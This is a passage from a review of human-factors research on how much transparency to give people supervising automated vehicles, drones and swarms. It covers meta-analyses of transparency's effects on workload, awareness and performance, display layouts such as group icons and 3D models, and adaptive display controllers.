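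At least five of the experiments described so far compared three or four displays of increasing detail, but none compared more than four. In Mercado's experiment, decisions kept improving up to the fullest display. In the ship experiment, more transparency improved awareness. In the experiment with the robotic mule, the benefit of projections faded on the fullest display, which suggests a peak but doesn't prove a decline. The second convoy experiment found no significant difference in decisions. Only the first convoy experiment found a clear peak, in how well people rejected wrong advice.

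Cummings and colleagues see the curve in an experiment in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were markedly worse with 16 than with 8 or 12, at both fast and slow paces. They add that air traffic control studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. But these results show only the falling side of the curve, and they come from changing the number of missiles or aircraft. They suggest a limit on how many a person can supervise, not a best amount of information to show about each one.

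## What do the studies show when taken together?

Many experiments on transparency have only a few dozen participants, so any one of them can miss a real effect or, by chance, appear to show one that doesn't exist. Reviewers combine experiments to reduce this problem. Some compare the findings in words, and most of these reviewers are cautiously optimistic about transparency. Others calculate an average effect, and two such analyses from 2023 reached different conclusions. One found a large benefit for accuracy, while the other did not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

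### From 1,714 articles to 17 studies

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments on how transparency affects awareness, workload or performance in safety-critical work. The search returned 1,714 articles published between 2000 and the first days of 2021. The reviewers cut these to 1,575 by removing duplicates, to 59 by reading titles and abstracts, and to 17 by reading the full texts. Nine of the 17 studies concerned military tasks, and the rest concerned cars, civil defence, aviation, a nuclear plant and a robot. All were published in or after 2014, when Chen and colleagues published the SAT model, and eight based their displays on that model.

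Nine studies measured situation awareness. Five found that it improved on at least one measure or in at least one experiment, and none found that it fell.

Only two studies found a higher workload with more transparency. In one, people watching a robotic mule took longer looks at the display when it showed more information. In the other, people supervising a simple robot gave higher NASA-TLX ratings, mainly for physical demand. This was odd because the task only added text to read, and the experimenters thought participants had counted the reading as physical effort. Four studies found a lower workload, and the others that reported results found no difference.

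In three studies, people became better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. Another three found no difference in decision accuracy, and none found a decline. Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. In three of those five, performance improved while awareness and workload stayed the same or improved, although one of the three also included an experiment in which performance got worse.

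The results depend on what the participants had to do.

| Participants' job | Studies | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the automation's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with contradictory results | Unchanged | Better decisions in three studies, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Better in three studies, at least in part | Lower in three studies, higher in one | Mostly better |
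| Only monitor | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Measured once, with no difference |

The evidence is strongest on how people judge proposals, but even there some results are hard to interpret. Airline pilots who had to find alternative landing sites for aircraft checked the software's suggestions less when the display was more transparent. They may have needed fewer checks, or they may have become complacent, and the same two explanations fit the experiment with paid checks.

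The main exception among the studies of supervision came from a nuclear control room, where licensed operators detected fewer deviations when separate displays showed what a plant-wide automated agent was doing.

The studies provide the least evidence about monitoring, during which participants could not intervene and usually had nothing to decide. A supervisor of a large, reliable fleet spends much of her time monitoring like this.

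### Putting a number on the benefit

To average results from different experiments, researchers convert them to a common scale. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two displays by the spread of the scores:

d = (average with the fuller display − average with the sparser one) ÷ standard deviation

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If one group uses the fuller display, another uses the sparser one, and *d* is 0.8, the average person in the first group does better than about 79% of the second.

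In July 2023, Sargent, Walter and Wickens published a meta-analysis of 81 studies. Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, report that it found a large benefit of transparency for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also improved awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

Relying more on advice can make people's decisions more accurate even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, and a new display makes people accept five percentage points more of its advice, whether right or wrong. Their decisions become three points more accurate, because they gain four points from correct advice and lose one from wrong advice. If the adviser were right only 40% of the time, the same change would make their decisions one point less accurate. An average benefit found in experiments with mostly reliable software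 may therefore not hold for unreliable software.

Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, took a stricter approach, accepting only randomised experiments and grouping them by how many types of information they added to the display. Of the 46 experiments that qualified, 30 measured task performance. In one analysis, she pooled ten that compared a display with and without a single extra type of information. She concludes from these ten, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, that we cannot say transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies.

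This result does not rule out an effect of transparency, because averaging ten experiments with widely varying results can leave it unclear whether the effect is zero or clearly positive. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies, checked for publication bias (journals' tendency to publish positive results), or pooled the results for workload, awareness or trust. But her own experiment gave a similar result. Twenty-four chemical engineering students used software that predicted when hydraulic parts needed replacing, and she found no evidence that showing the reasons for its predictions improved performance, trust or workload.

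A more recent analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues avoids comparing unlike tasks by pooling six experiments from their own laboratory, all of which had people choose between two unmanned vehicles with the help of imperfect advice from software. The last two experiments, with 73 and 88 participants, found no significant gain from a more transparent display in people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong, but the pooled data from all six did show a gain. With the more transparent display, people accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. However, they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the software in general.

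In the last experiment, the effect on accepting correct advice was *d* = 0.46. Each person used both displays, so *d* here is the average improvement relative to how much the improvement varied from person to person. A value of 0.46 means roughly two in three people improved. It is not directly comparable with a *d* calculated between separate groups.

| Review | Studies or experiments | Performance | Workload |
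|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, 2017 | 5 | Better with reasoning, sometimes worse with more | Unchanged |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, 2022 | 17 | Mostly better or unchanged | Higher in two studies |
| Sargent and colleagues, 2023 | 81 | Large gain in accuracy, medium gain in speed | No cost, as later papers summarise it |
| Rajabiyazdi, 2023 | 10 pooled, out of 46 | No average gain established | Not pooled |
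| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | More correct advice accepted, wrong advice rejected no more often | Lower |

### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews cover different experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded technical reports, and Wright and colleagues published their full account of the convoy experiments as a technical report. None of the tasks in the review by Van de Merwe and colleagues matches the convoy task, so their finding that no study reported less accurate decisions does not cover the clearest case of extra information doing harm. Bhaskara included the convoy experiments and concluded that too much information may overwhelm people.

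Two other reviews from 2020, one by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft and one by Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, each covered five studies, two of which appeared in both. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft saw emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, while Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson found the evidence incomplete or inconclusive. Even when overlapping reviews agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely partly on the same participants.

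The reviews also differ in what they count as transparency. According to Pharmer and colleagues, Sargent's analysis included displays of the raw data behind the advice, ratings of the software's confidence, and instructions about how its algorithm works. Those instructions take up no room on the display and no reading time during the task, so an average that combines them with on-screen explanations is a poor measure of how much attention the explanations require.

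Even experimenters who use the SAT model interpret its levels differently. In the robotic mule study, researchers added reasoning, projections and uncertainty one at a time. Tatasciore and colleagues compared a level 1 display with one that covered all three levels, so "more transparency" meant a much larger increase in information. This difference may explain part of the disagreement between the meta-analyses. Rajabiyazdi's ten experiments each added only one type of information, which should usually help less than adding several at once.

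The same information can also have opposite effects in similar tasks. Bhaskara reports that people found Mercado's system easier to use when it showed its reasoning and uncertainties. In a similar experiment by Stowers and colleagues, adding information about uncertainty lowered the ratings. Experiments on explainable AI have also produced conflicting results about whether explanations help, so Haag (2024) used meta-analysis in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*.

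Differences in measurement add to the confusion. In one study of helicopter crews in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, transparency improved awareness as measured by SAGAT but not by SART. Of the two studies that measured how long people fixated on the display, only one found longer fixations with transparency.

The studies in that review had between 10 and 176 participants, and the small ones could easily have missed a real effect. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that they needed 73 people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they had found before (a *d* of 0.43). With ten people using both displays, the chance would have been roughly one in four. This matters most for the findings on workload. A small study that finds no significant rise may have had too few participants to detect one, but a reviewer who tallies results will record that transparency did not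 increase workload.

Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other laypeople. Four used people with relevant experience (nuclear operators, airline pilots and, in two cases, car drivers), and one did not describe its participants. It is hard to predict which way the reliance on laypeople biases the results, because an expert may understand at a glance a symbol that a student has to puzzle over, but may also have less need of an explanation.

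Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate average effects because some studies published few statistics, and Rajabiyazdi had the same problem. If researchers are more likely to give full figures for statistically significant results, pooling only the experiments with full figures will make transparency look better than it is.

### How many units the participants had

None of these reviewers grouped the experiments by the number of units a person supervised. Rajabiyazdi grouped hers by the number of tasks and the skill they required, and van de Merwe and colleagues grouped theirs by the participants' job. But van de Merwe's task descriptions and reference list give enough detail to roughly count the units in the 17 studies.

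In five of the studies, and probably a sixth, participants dealt with several unmanned vehicles at once. Three of these used an adviser that proposed plans for a group of vehicles, as in Mercado's experiment. The probable sixth involved a helicopter crew working with unmanned aircraft. Two more studies used air traffic tasks, in which people also think about many aircraft but do not supervise them as automated units.

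In most of these studies, the display explained a plan or a recommendation. With such a display, the amount of explanation depends on how many decisions the software presents at once, and a plan for 20 drones may need no more text than a plan for five. Only two studies seem to have had each unit give information about itself, both by T. Chen (not the Chen of the SAT model), Campbell and colleagues, published in 2014 and 2015. Participants managed several drones of different types. The drones could show their past, present and planned flight paths and send messages about what they were able to do. One message contained a request for the person to control the drone's altitude and speed, and a note that the drone could still follow its route.

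When the drones gave this information, participants were more aware of the situation, reported a lower workload and found more of the items they were searching for. Both studies that found a higher workload used a single robot, so the review contains no sign that transparency becomes a burden as soon as there are several units. But the favourable evidence on units that report on themselves comes from one research team, which called the earlier of its two studies preliminary.

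An average drawn mostly from experiments with few units could mislead the designer of a large fleet's display, because the extra work per unit may be too small to notice there. In the earlier example, one extra second of reading per look took up 50% of the supervisor's time with 20 units but only 2.5% with one. A participant with one robot would hardly change her workload rating for an extra 2.5% of her time.

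The effect may also vary greatly between settings, so Rajabiyazdi distinguishes the average effect from the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new system would probably lie. Suppose, using invented figures, that the average *d* were 0.3 and the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.4 across settings. The effect would then lie between about −0.5 and 1.1 in 95% of settings, and transparency would make performance worse in almost a quarter of them. Even this interval may be too narrow for a fleet of 100 drones, which differs from the typical experiment much more than another experiment would.

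### Is transparency a free lunch?

Van de Merwe and colleagues use "free lunch" for the possibility that transparency could ease Endsley's automation conundrum without giving up the benefits of automation. In practice, this would mean that people perform better without a higher workload. Mercado and colleagues had already described their results as benefits "without additional costs", in contrast to earlier research in which better performance came with a higher workload and slower responses. In 2024, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarised the reviews as showing that transparency can make people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

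For people who judge one recommendation at a time, most of the evidence suggests that transparency does not increase workload. None of the six such studies in van de Merwe's review found an increase, and the pooled results of Tatasciore and colleagues show a decrease. But transparency may have other drawbacks. The same pooled results show that it made people more inclined to agree with the software, and the navigators in the ship experiment took longer to understand the fuller displays. Transparency also did not make up for a lack of time in the experiment by Tatasciore and Loft.

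Showing people more information about automation can raise their workload when they have several tasks to do at once. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators work on four simultaneous tasks in a simulation. Automation could take over some of the work when a model indicated that their workload called for it. The display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions in half of the sessions, and hid this information in the other half. When the information was shown, the aviators' workload was significantly higher, and they were worse at handling several tasks, monitoring the system, understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. The effects on both workload and awareness were large.

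Bond reports a similar problem in an experiment with three levels of transparency. As transparency increased, participants' workload rose and they became overwhelmed, with no measurable change in their awareness or their performance at a fishing task.

Neither experiment involved a fleet, and a better designer might have improved the particular displays each one tested. But like a fleet supervisor, the aviators had to divide their attention between the automation and other things, whereas most participants in the adviser experiments could give each recommendation their full attention. Those adviser experiments provide the best support for the free-lunch claim. For a supervisor with 20 units that each display explanations, the claim rests mainly on the two drone studies by T. Chen and colleagues.

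## Does it matter how and where the information is shown?

The same facts can take a supervisor much longer to read on one display than on another. Suppose she wants to know which of her 20 drones has the least battery charge. If the display lists 20 percentages, she has to read them all and remember the lowest so far. If it draws 20 bars side by side, she can pick out the shortest almost at a glance, and the time this saves adds up in a large fleet.

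Some apparent information overload may come from poor presentation. The drone operators in Porat and colleagues' study checked a drone's health much faster when a better screen replaced their paper checklist. But the new screen also compared the readings for them, so presentation alone may not explain the improvement. Few experiments keep the facts the same and change only their form or location, which is necessary to separate the effect of design from that of the amount of information.

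### On the robots or at the edges of the screen

Patel and colleagues, who described the automated warehouse, also tested where a display should put information about robots. They had 18 students work in pairs with nine small, real robots. Each student watched the robots through a tablet's camera and gave orders by dragging virtual copies of the robots and objects across the screen. A pair had eight minutes to move six objects into a goal area and could earn up to eight points. Each pair played once with each of four displays, in random order.

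One display gave no feedback. A second display marked each robot with an arrow for its heading and a word such as "idle" or "error" for its status, and it showed the partner's commands on the robots and objects they involved. Students saw this information only for robots and objects in the camera's view.

A third display put information at the edges of the screen. Each of the nine robots had an icon that lit up when the robot was working and flashed a red exclamation mark when it failed. Other icons showed which objects were moving and which one the partner had reserved, and a log listed the partner's last three actions. The fourth display combined the information on the robots with the information at the edges.

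| What the students rated | Displays, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Amount of information | Both; robots and edges tied; none |
| Effort | Both; robots; edges; none |
| Frustration | Edges; both; robots; none |
| Clarity of the information | Robots; edges; both; none |
| Understanding of what the robots were doing | Robots; edges; both; none |
| Understanding of the partner's intentions | Both; edges; robots; none |
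| Overall trust | Edges; both; robots and none tied |

All 18 students liked the combined display best and the one without feedback least. The combined display also ranked best for effort, even though it showed the most information. Yet the students found the information clearest when it appeared only on the robots. They may have liked having everything available but found the full screen harder to read.

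The order of the three informative displays is tentative because Patel and colleagues don't report comparisons between individual displays. The four displays differed significantly as a set in every row of the table, but much of that difference may come from the display without feedback, which ranked last or tied for last every time.

The scores did not differ significantly between displays. With only nine pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The pairs also improved with practice, which may have hidden one. The students rated their own awareness using SART, so the experiment doesn't show whether they knew more about the robots with one display than with another.

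The displays differed in content as well as position. The icons at the edges covered all nine robots at once, while the labels on the robots covered only those in view but also showed their heading. Patel and colleagues conclude that labels on the robots are better for following the robots, and panels at the edges are better for following a partner. These advantages may depend less on where the information appeared than on what each display included.

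In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021) repeated the comparison with 14 other students, who controlled simulated robots through a web browser. The information was again clearest when it appeared only on the robots, and 13 of the 14 students called the robots' status labels the most useful feature. The panels at the edges ranked worst for effort, below even the display without feedback, though this time the differences in effort were just short of significant. Scores again did not differ significantly, but most pairs moved every object before time ran out, so a better display could have raised scores only a little.

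The students' preferences were clearer in this remote version. Patel and colleagues suspect that in the laboratory, students were too busy avoiding the robots and each other to pay full attention to the screen. A display that works well at a desk may therefore be less useful to a supervisor walking around a warehouse.

Information also has to arrive promptly. In a further test, 20 people worked alone with screens that updated at intervals ranging from almost zero to two and a half seconds. Intervals of up to half a second hardly bothered them, but they could not ignore intervals of two seconds or more.

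### Talking instead of reading

When several people supervise the same robots, they can share some information without using the screen. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) gave another 18 students, working in pairs, the same task with nine real robots. Each pair did the task once without any communication, once with only talking and gestures, once with only the display showing each student what the other was doing, and once with both.

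The students rated the amount and quality of information highest when they had both channels, followed by talking alone and then the shared display alone. All 18 preferred having both. Talking alone ranked highest for understanding the partner's intentions, but students rated the system more predictable with the shared display than with talking. Neither workload nor scores differed significantly among the three setups. Pairs talked mainly at the start, to agree on a plan, and near the end, to coordinate the last few objects.

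Workload did differ among the 14 students in the remote version. Mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration all ranked lowest when students could both talk and see each other's actions on the screen. The second source of information reduced workload, perhaps because asking a partner "are you taking the big box?" is easier than working it out from the robots' movements.

These results may not hold for larger teams, because people in a pair only have to communicate with each other. The larger teams in Porat and colleagues' study had trouble coordinating, and a shared list of reported vehicles might have helped them avoid some duplicate reports.

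### Feedback beside the components

Some of the best evidence that the location of information matters comes from three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed operators in nuclear control-room simulators. Feedback about the automation helped when it appeared beside the components the automation controlled. Separate displays about a plant-wide agent did not help, and operators detected fewer deviations with them.

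One possible reason is that consulting a separate display takes more time and attention. An operator who checks a pump on the plant diagram can read a note beside it in the same glance. To use a separate display, she has to look away, find the relevant entry and work out which part of the plant it refers to. Meanwhile, she may miss a change in the plant.

Another possibility is that operators become complacent, feeling less need to check the plant themselves when they can see that the agent is carrying out its plan. If so, moving the same information onto the plant diagram might not solve the problem. An agent that works across the whole plant may also be harder to explain than a controller for one pump, wherever the explanation appears.

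The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the type of automation and the location of the information changed together. A fairer test would show the plant-wide agent's actions beside the affected components to half of the operators and on a separate display to the other half.

For a drone supervisor, the equivalent of the plant diagram is usually the map. If a note appears beside a drone's symbol, she doesn't have to match a list entry to a position on the map. But 20 notes on a crowded map can cover each other or the drones, so this works less well as the fleet grows.

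### Every drone or one icon for the group

With hundreds of units, a designer can show one symbol for the whole group instead of one for each unit. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) tested this with four simulated groups of 200 drones each. Each group searched a city for targets of different value and gradually built up support for one of them, much as a swarm of bees chooses a new hive. The participant could tell a group to investigate a target, abandon it or settle on it. The aim was to have each group choose the most valuable target within its range, then do so again from its new position.

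One display showed all 800 drones, coloured by whether they were still exploring, favoured a target or had committed to one. The other showed one icon for each group instead of individual drones, and each icon had four sections that grew brighter as more drones entered the corresponding state. Each target's icon showed its value and level of support. In both displays, participants could open windows with exact numbers.

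| Averages for 28 people per display | Every drone | One icon per group |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Most valuable target chosen | 75% | 88% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 62 | 57 |
| Mental demand (weighted, at most 33) | 19 | 24 |

People with the group icons knew more, made better choices and decided faster, all by statistically significant margins. They also reported significantly more mental demand, although their overall workload was slightly lower. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that working out what a group was doing took more thought when people could not watch its drones move.

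The drones could also choose targets without a human. In simulations, they picked the best target about 74% of the time and took 4.8 minutes. People who saw every drone sped up the decisions but hardly improved their accuracy. Only people who saw group icons made clearly better choices than the drones.

The group icons probably helped because their brightness directly shows roughly how many drones favour a target, which a person would otherwise have to estimate from 200 moving marks. Reduced clutter does not seem to explain the advantage. Roundtree and colleagues found that the marks for all 800 drones covered about 2.5% of the screen, less than two open information windows did. People with the group icons opened so many windows that their screens were slightly fuller on average.

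The comparison has a serious weakness because Roundtree and colleagues combined two separate experiments, one with the individual drones at Oregon State University and one with the group icons at Vanderbilt University. The participants had similar spatial ability and video game experience, but they used different software and monitors. The gap of 25 percentage points in awareness is large, but the different settings may account for part of it.

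The task also favoured the group icons. Participants answered questions such as which groups were investigating a certain target and whether support for a target would fall. They never had to find a particular drone or notice that it had failed. A supervisor responsible for the safety of each drone might do worse with a display that doesn't show individual drones.

### What a summary hides

Suppose an icon shows that a group of 20 drones has an average battery charge of 60%. All 20 may be at 60%, or 19 may be at 63% and one at 3%, about to crash. If the display also showed the lowest charge in the group, the supervisor would notice the drone in danger and would have only two numbers to read, instead of one for each of the 20 drones.

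A summary of positions can mislead in the same way. If half of a swarm is north of a target and the other half is equally far south, the centre of the swarm is on the target even though no robot is near it. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example. In the study, 31 people used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots to a target in an arena 120 metres wide. The robots could not detect hazards such as fire or falling rocks. Participants received alerts about these hazards, marked dangerous squares on the map for the robots to avoid, and swiped across the screen to push robots in a new direction.

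Each person did six tasks, for a total of 186. The nearest robot ended within 12 metres of the target in 98% of the tasks, and at least half of the surviving robots did so in 85%. The centre of the swarm ended that close in 67%, and the farthest robot in 19%. In their summary, Wattearachchi and colleagues mistakenly describe the 67% figure for the centre of the swarm as the share of tasks in which more than half of the robots arrived.

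These distances also leave out the robots that participants lost. When the hazards moved around, the surviving robots ended up close to the target, but participants typically lost seven of the 20. When hazards appeared here and there, they lost three or four. Someone who saw only the survivors' positions would think that participants had coped equally well with both. The tablet avoided this problem by leaving lost robots on the map in light blue. (Wattearachchi and colleagues tested no other display, so their results don't show how much this one helped.)

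In Roundtree and colleagues' study, a few drones sometimes got lost and stayed behind when their group moved to a new position. These drones could not receive further orders and might keep investigating a target after the participant had told the group to abandon it. The display would then still show some support for that target, which may be why some participants repeated the order.

Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the display should report zero support as soon as someone gives the order, and that it could stop showing lost drones after a while. This would make the display easier to understand by making it less accurate. It would suit a person whose only job is to choose targets, but not one who has to get all the drones home.

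The best level of detail therefore depends on what the supervisor needs to know. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, mention earlier work in which they compared heat maps of a swarm with displays of individual drones. People preferred heat maps for large swarms, urgent tasks and tracking progress, but preferred to see individual drones when looking for errors. A supervisor needs both, because she has to follow the mission and deal with faults. The display could show an icon for each group, which she opens to see the drones inside, but she would need a reason to open it, and the 60% average in the battery example would not give her one.

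### Sharper pictures

In their 2023 experiment, Abioye and colleagues examined the quality of images instead of the number of symbols. They recruited 120 people online to search a park for casualties with a small swarm of simulated drones. The drones sent back blurry pictures, and participants had to decide whether each one showed a person or something else, such as an animal or a tree. In half of the conditions, participants could press a button to send another drone to take a sharper picture, but they had to wait for it.

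| | Blurry pictures only | Sharper pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged | 720 | 656 |
| Judged correctly | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Casualties dismissed as something else | 83 | 49 |
| Other objects mistaken for casualties | 113 | 37 |
| Average workload rating | 4.1 | 4.8 |

People with the extra button judged fewer pictures but made less than half as many mistakes. They also reported a higher workload and more trust in the swarm. Both groups did two eight-minute sessions, one with eight pictures and one with 12. Their workload and trust did not differ significantly between the sessions.

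Abioye and colleagues consider the two groups' overall performance similar, partly because their combined score gives speed twice the weight of accuracy. The result changes with different weights. Speed may matter most if rescuers can check every report. But if there are only a few rescue teams, each false alarm keeps one away from someone who needs help, and a real casualty who is dismissed may die. People did better on both measures of error with the sharper pictures.

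People used the button for 47% of the pictures they judged. They were right about 88% of these and 86% of the others, which suggests that they mainly used it when they found a picture difficult. They may also have left some difficult pictures unjudged. If the drones had always sent sharp pictures, people would have had to wait for every picture, even those they could have judged at once.

### The fleet as a tabletop model

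A map on a flat screen cannot easily show that one drone is above another or behind a building. FleetScape, the system that Xu and colleagues tested with six drone pilots, replaces the map with a three-dimensional miniature of the city. The pilot sees it through a headset, as if it stood on a table, and can turn it, enlarge it or move around it. The commanders in the OFFSET exercise also followed their swarm in a virtual model.

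FleetScape shows the selected drone in detail, with its direction, status and the area its camera covers, and reduces the others to simple markers such as rings. With 15 drones, the pilot sees one detailed drone and up to 14 simple markers, so the amount of detail hardly grows with the fleet.

The pilots' reactions to early versions changed the design. At first, the model automatically centred, rotated, zoomed in on and followed any drone the pilot selected. This made it faster to take control of that drone, but pilots lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers switched to a gentler zoom. The designers had also hoped the model alone would be enough, but pilots wanted a stable overview and a compact list of alerts too, so the final version has a small flat map and a status board.

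More detail did not help every pilot. The model could show clouds of points marking the surfaces the drones had scanned. Some pilots used them to judge coverage, but one turned them off to reduce clutter, and another confused them with the points the drones still had to inspect.

The pilots' average awareness of the mission fell only slightly as the fleet grew, but this average combines two opposite trends. Their scores on which buildings had drones working on them rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with 15. Their scores on how many buildings had finished surfaces, which required them to keep track of progress, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The question about where drones were working may have become easier, because 15 drones spread over five buildings usually leave few buildings without one.

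Productivity is also hard to interpret. Each drone inspected an average of 39.6 points in a fleet of five and 32.1 in a fleet of 15. But 15 drones at that rate inspect about 480 of the mission's 532 points, so the larger fleet may have been running out of points to inspect.

The pilots liked the model and used it more than the other views, but Xu and colleagues did not compare FleetScape with an ordinary screen, so the study cannot show whether the pilots would have known less with a flat map. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for example by the building they were inspecting, so that a pilot could monitor groups instead of individual drones. Grouping would bring back the problem that a group's symbol hides details about the drones in it.

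### Signals by touch

A supervisor watching several screens may have no visual attention to spare, even if the screens are well designed. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* describes an experiment in which 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone and received warnings through a vibrating vest. Up to three other vehicles approached it from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, arriving in little more than three seconds. These hazards could come from eight positions around the car or 14 around the drone, including above and below.

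People did the task with four camera views on screens, with a vibrating vest while the screens were off, and with both. The location of the vibration indicated where the hazard was. People rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone, and their workload did not increase. Monitoring the drone led to lower awareness and a higher workload than monitoring the car.

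The vest indicated the position of each hazard directly, whereas people with only the screens had to find the hazards in four camera views. That advantage has little to do with touch, and an arrow on the screen pointing at each hazard might have helped just as much. The researchers also measured awareness only with SART, which partly reflects confidence. A clear vibration on one side of the body could make people feel confident whether or not they know what is coming.

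Presenting information by touch may itself help, because two tasks interfere less if they use different senses, according to a theory by the psychologist Christopher Wickens. In a meta-analysis, adding touch signals improved performance most when workload was high, which is when a supervisor of many units would need them.

But each participant monitored only one vehicle at a time. If a supervisor of 20 drones wore the same vest, a vibration on her left shoulder could mean that something was approaching any of them from the left. The vest would need a second code to identify the drone, such as a different rhythm for each. She would have to learn 20 rhythms and tell them apart within three seconds, perhaps while two or three drones sent warnings at once.

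## Who should decide what the supervisor sees?

Even a well-designed display can show only some of the available information. Designers usually choose what to show in advance and give every supervisor the same display all the time. They could instead let the supervisor choose, have software adjust the display to her trust and workload, put an agent between her and the units, or program each unit to contact her only when something is wrong.

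### The supervisor chooses

A display has adaptable transparency if the supervisor can change how much it shows. She knows better than any designer whether she is busy or puzzled, and she may read details more carefully if she has asked for them.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in the last two of the six experiments they pooled. Students did the usual vehicle-choice task for 150 missions, with advice that was wrong 20% of the time. They had the basic display for 50 missions, the detailed one for 50, and a choice between the two for the other 50. In the first of these two experiments, they inspected each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and picked a display before they saw the advice. In the second, they started with the basic display and could add the details at any time with one click.

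| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the details | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose them | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose them | 4 | 12 |

The details appeared at once and did not clutter the screen, but students still chose not to see them on more than half of the missions. In the first experiment, they chose the details for missions they rated as harder, at an average of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. They chose the details on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference, even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

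Having the choice did not make students better at telling good advice from bad. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of the correct advice when they could choose, compared with 88% with the basic display and 92% with the detailed one. They rejected wrong advice about as often in all three cases. They also reported a higher workload when they had to choose, but not in the second experiment.

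These results do not rule out a benefit from choosing when to see the details. The detailed display helped little in these two experiments, so choosing when to see it could not have helped much either. Students also chose the details mainly for difficult missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway, so it is hard to judge whether they chose well. In an earlier experiment described by Tatasciore and colleagues, people requested details on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the details in a fixed order, and they were about as accurate.

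A more basic weakness is that the supervisor has to suspect that she needs more information. Students asked for help with missions that looked difficult, but the software could also be wrong about an easy one. With 20 drones, the supervisor would have to decide repeatedly which to ask about, and a drone flying smoothly to the wrong place would not prompt her to ask.

### The system adapts to the supervisor

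Adaptive transparency leaves the decision to software, which adds information when the supervisor seems to need it and removes it when she seems overloaded. The software can't measure her trust or workload directly, so it has to infer them from what she does.

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and colleagues built a controller of this kind for a simulated search of 15 buildings. A robot surveyed each building and reported, with 70% accuracy, whether gunmen were inside. The participant then chose light or heavy armour. The sparsest display showed only the robot's report and its advice on armour. The medium display added a bar for the level of danger the robot had sensed, and the fullest also showed seven thermal images from inside the building.

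The controller is based on a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden.

| Part of the model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Observations | Whether the participant agrees with the robot, and how long she takes to decide |
| Actions | The robot's recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and the amount of information shown (low, medium or high) |
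| Reward | A penalty for time lost through bad decisions and for time spent deciding |

Of the three parts of an action, the controller can change only the amount of information. After each decision, it updates its estimate of the participant's state, using probabilities that Akash and colleagues calculated from the behaviour of 196 people. In the model, a person with high trust agrees with the robot 98% of the time, and a person with low trust 0.3% of the time. If the controller considers both equally likely and the participant agrees, the probability of high trust rises from 50% to 99.7%. The controller then picks the display with the best expected reward over the coming buildings, where

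reward = −[*w* × seconds lost through the choice of armour + (1 − *w*) × seconds taken to choose]

A search takes three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, but a participant who meets gunmen in light armour loses another 20 seconds. When the robot reports that a building is safe, it is wrong 30% of the time, so searching in light armour takes an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds. Searching in heavy armour takes seven, so a participant with no other information should wear it even when the robot reports that the building is safe. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, so someone who always knew which ones did would average five seconds. The thermal images can therefore save at most two seconds per building compared with always wearing heavy armour.

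With *w* at 0.5, a second of reading counts as much as a second lost through a bad decision, and the controller never showed the images. With *w* at 0.91, a second lost that way counts about ten times as much as a second of reading. At this setting, the controller showed the images when the participant very probably trusted the robot, to discourage her from following it blindly.

Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the controller on 197 other people. People made the best decisions when they always had the fullest display, but they also took longest. With the controllers, both decision quality and speed fell between those of the fullest and sparsest displays. A designer can thus use *w* to choose a compromise between quality and speed. However, showing the displays in random order might also have produced results in between. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so we can't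 tell how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed.

The estimates are also crude. "Trust" in this model is almost the same as having agreed with the robot, so a participant who studied the images and agreed for good reasons looks like one who agreed without thinking. Slow responses count as a sign of high workload, so the controller may classify careful reading as strain and remove the information the person was using.

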